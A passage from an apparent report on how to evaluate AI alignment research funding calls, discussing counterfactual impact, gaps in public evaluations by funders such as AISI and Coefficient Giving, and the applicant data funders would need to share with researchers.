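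Conference totals also leave out some of the people that alignment calls most want to attract. The totals cover only ten conferences, so they miss economists and physicists who publish only in their fields' main journals, and theorists who post proofs online without submitting them to a conference.

Total paper counts might be more useful for comparing topics. If the number of papers on areas that Open Philanthropy starred in its 2025 call grows faster from 2026 than the number on similar areas it left out, the call may be part of the reason. But funders often choose topics that are about to grow anyway.

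### Evaluations so far

No one seems to have published an evaluation that estimates what a large alignment call added, including AISI, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and outside researchers. A funder may have done one internally, or published one that is hard to find. The public evidence is mostly grantmakers' accounts of their own successes, critics' complaints about particular grants, and what outsiders can infer from winners' later careers.

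The newest calls are too recent to evaluate, but Open Philanthropy's 2021 call is old enough. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, presumably still has the applications, including the ones it rejected.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to hold monthly calls with most of the teams it funds and to track measures agreed with them. Final reports will follow a standard template and come with any financial and impact assessments that AISI requires. These reports should show whether the teams did what they promised, but not what they would have done without the funding, unless AISI also collects information about the applicants it rejected.

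### What funders would need to release

Outsiders could do much of this work if funders gave them the following data.

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores for every full proposal, the funding line, and why each unfunded proposal failed | What would have happened anyway, by comparing near-misses |
| Money requested and awarded, with start and end dates | Research the grants paid for |
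| Other grants that applicants held, applied for or won later | What would have happened anyway; gains to unfunded applicants |
| Confidential answers about what applicants would do if refused | What would have happened anyway |
| Everyone hired with the money, and their previous job and other offers | Alignment work displaced; other research given up |
| Projects that winners dropped or postponed | Alignment work displaced; other research given up |
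| Papers, code and main subjects of winners and losers, from several years before the call to several years after | All of these |

The list of hires may be the most neglected item. A funder could easily ask each winner for it, and without it nobody can tell whether a winner hired a physicist who would otherwise have gone into finance or a postdoc who turned down another alignment group.

Funders have good reasons not to publish all this. Few professors want colleagues to know that they applied and lost, and with only 41 unfunded proposals, readers could easily guess who the applicants were even without names. But funders can share the data privately with a few researchers. For the SINERGIA study, the Swiss foundation wrote to the applicants and gave them a chance to object, then gave Ayoubi and colleagues every application, including its score and the final decision.

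An alignment funder could use the application form to ask for permission to follow up on applicants' work, before anyone knows who has won. AISI could still ask its 800 applicants what they have been working on. It is probably too late to ask what they would have done if AISI had decided differently, because winners would want to seem grateful and rejected applicants might want to show that they had managed well without the money.
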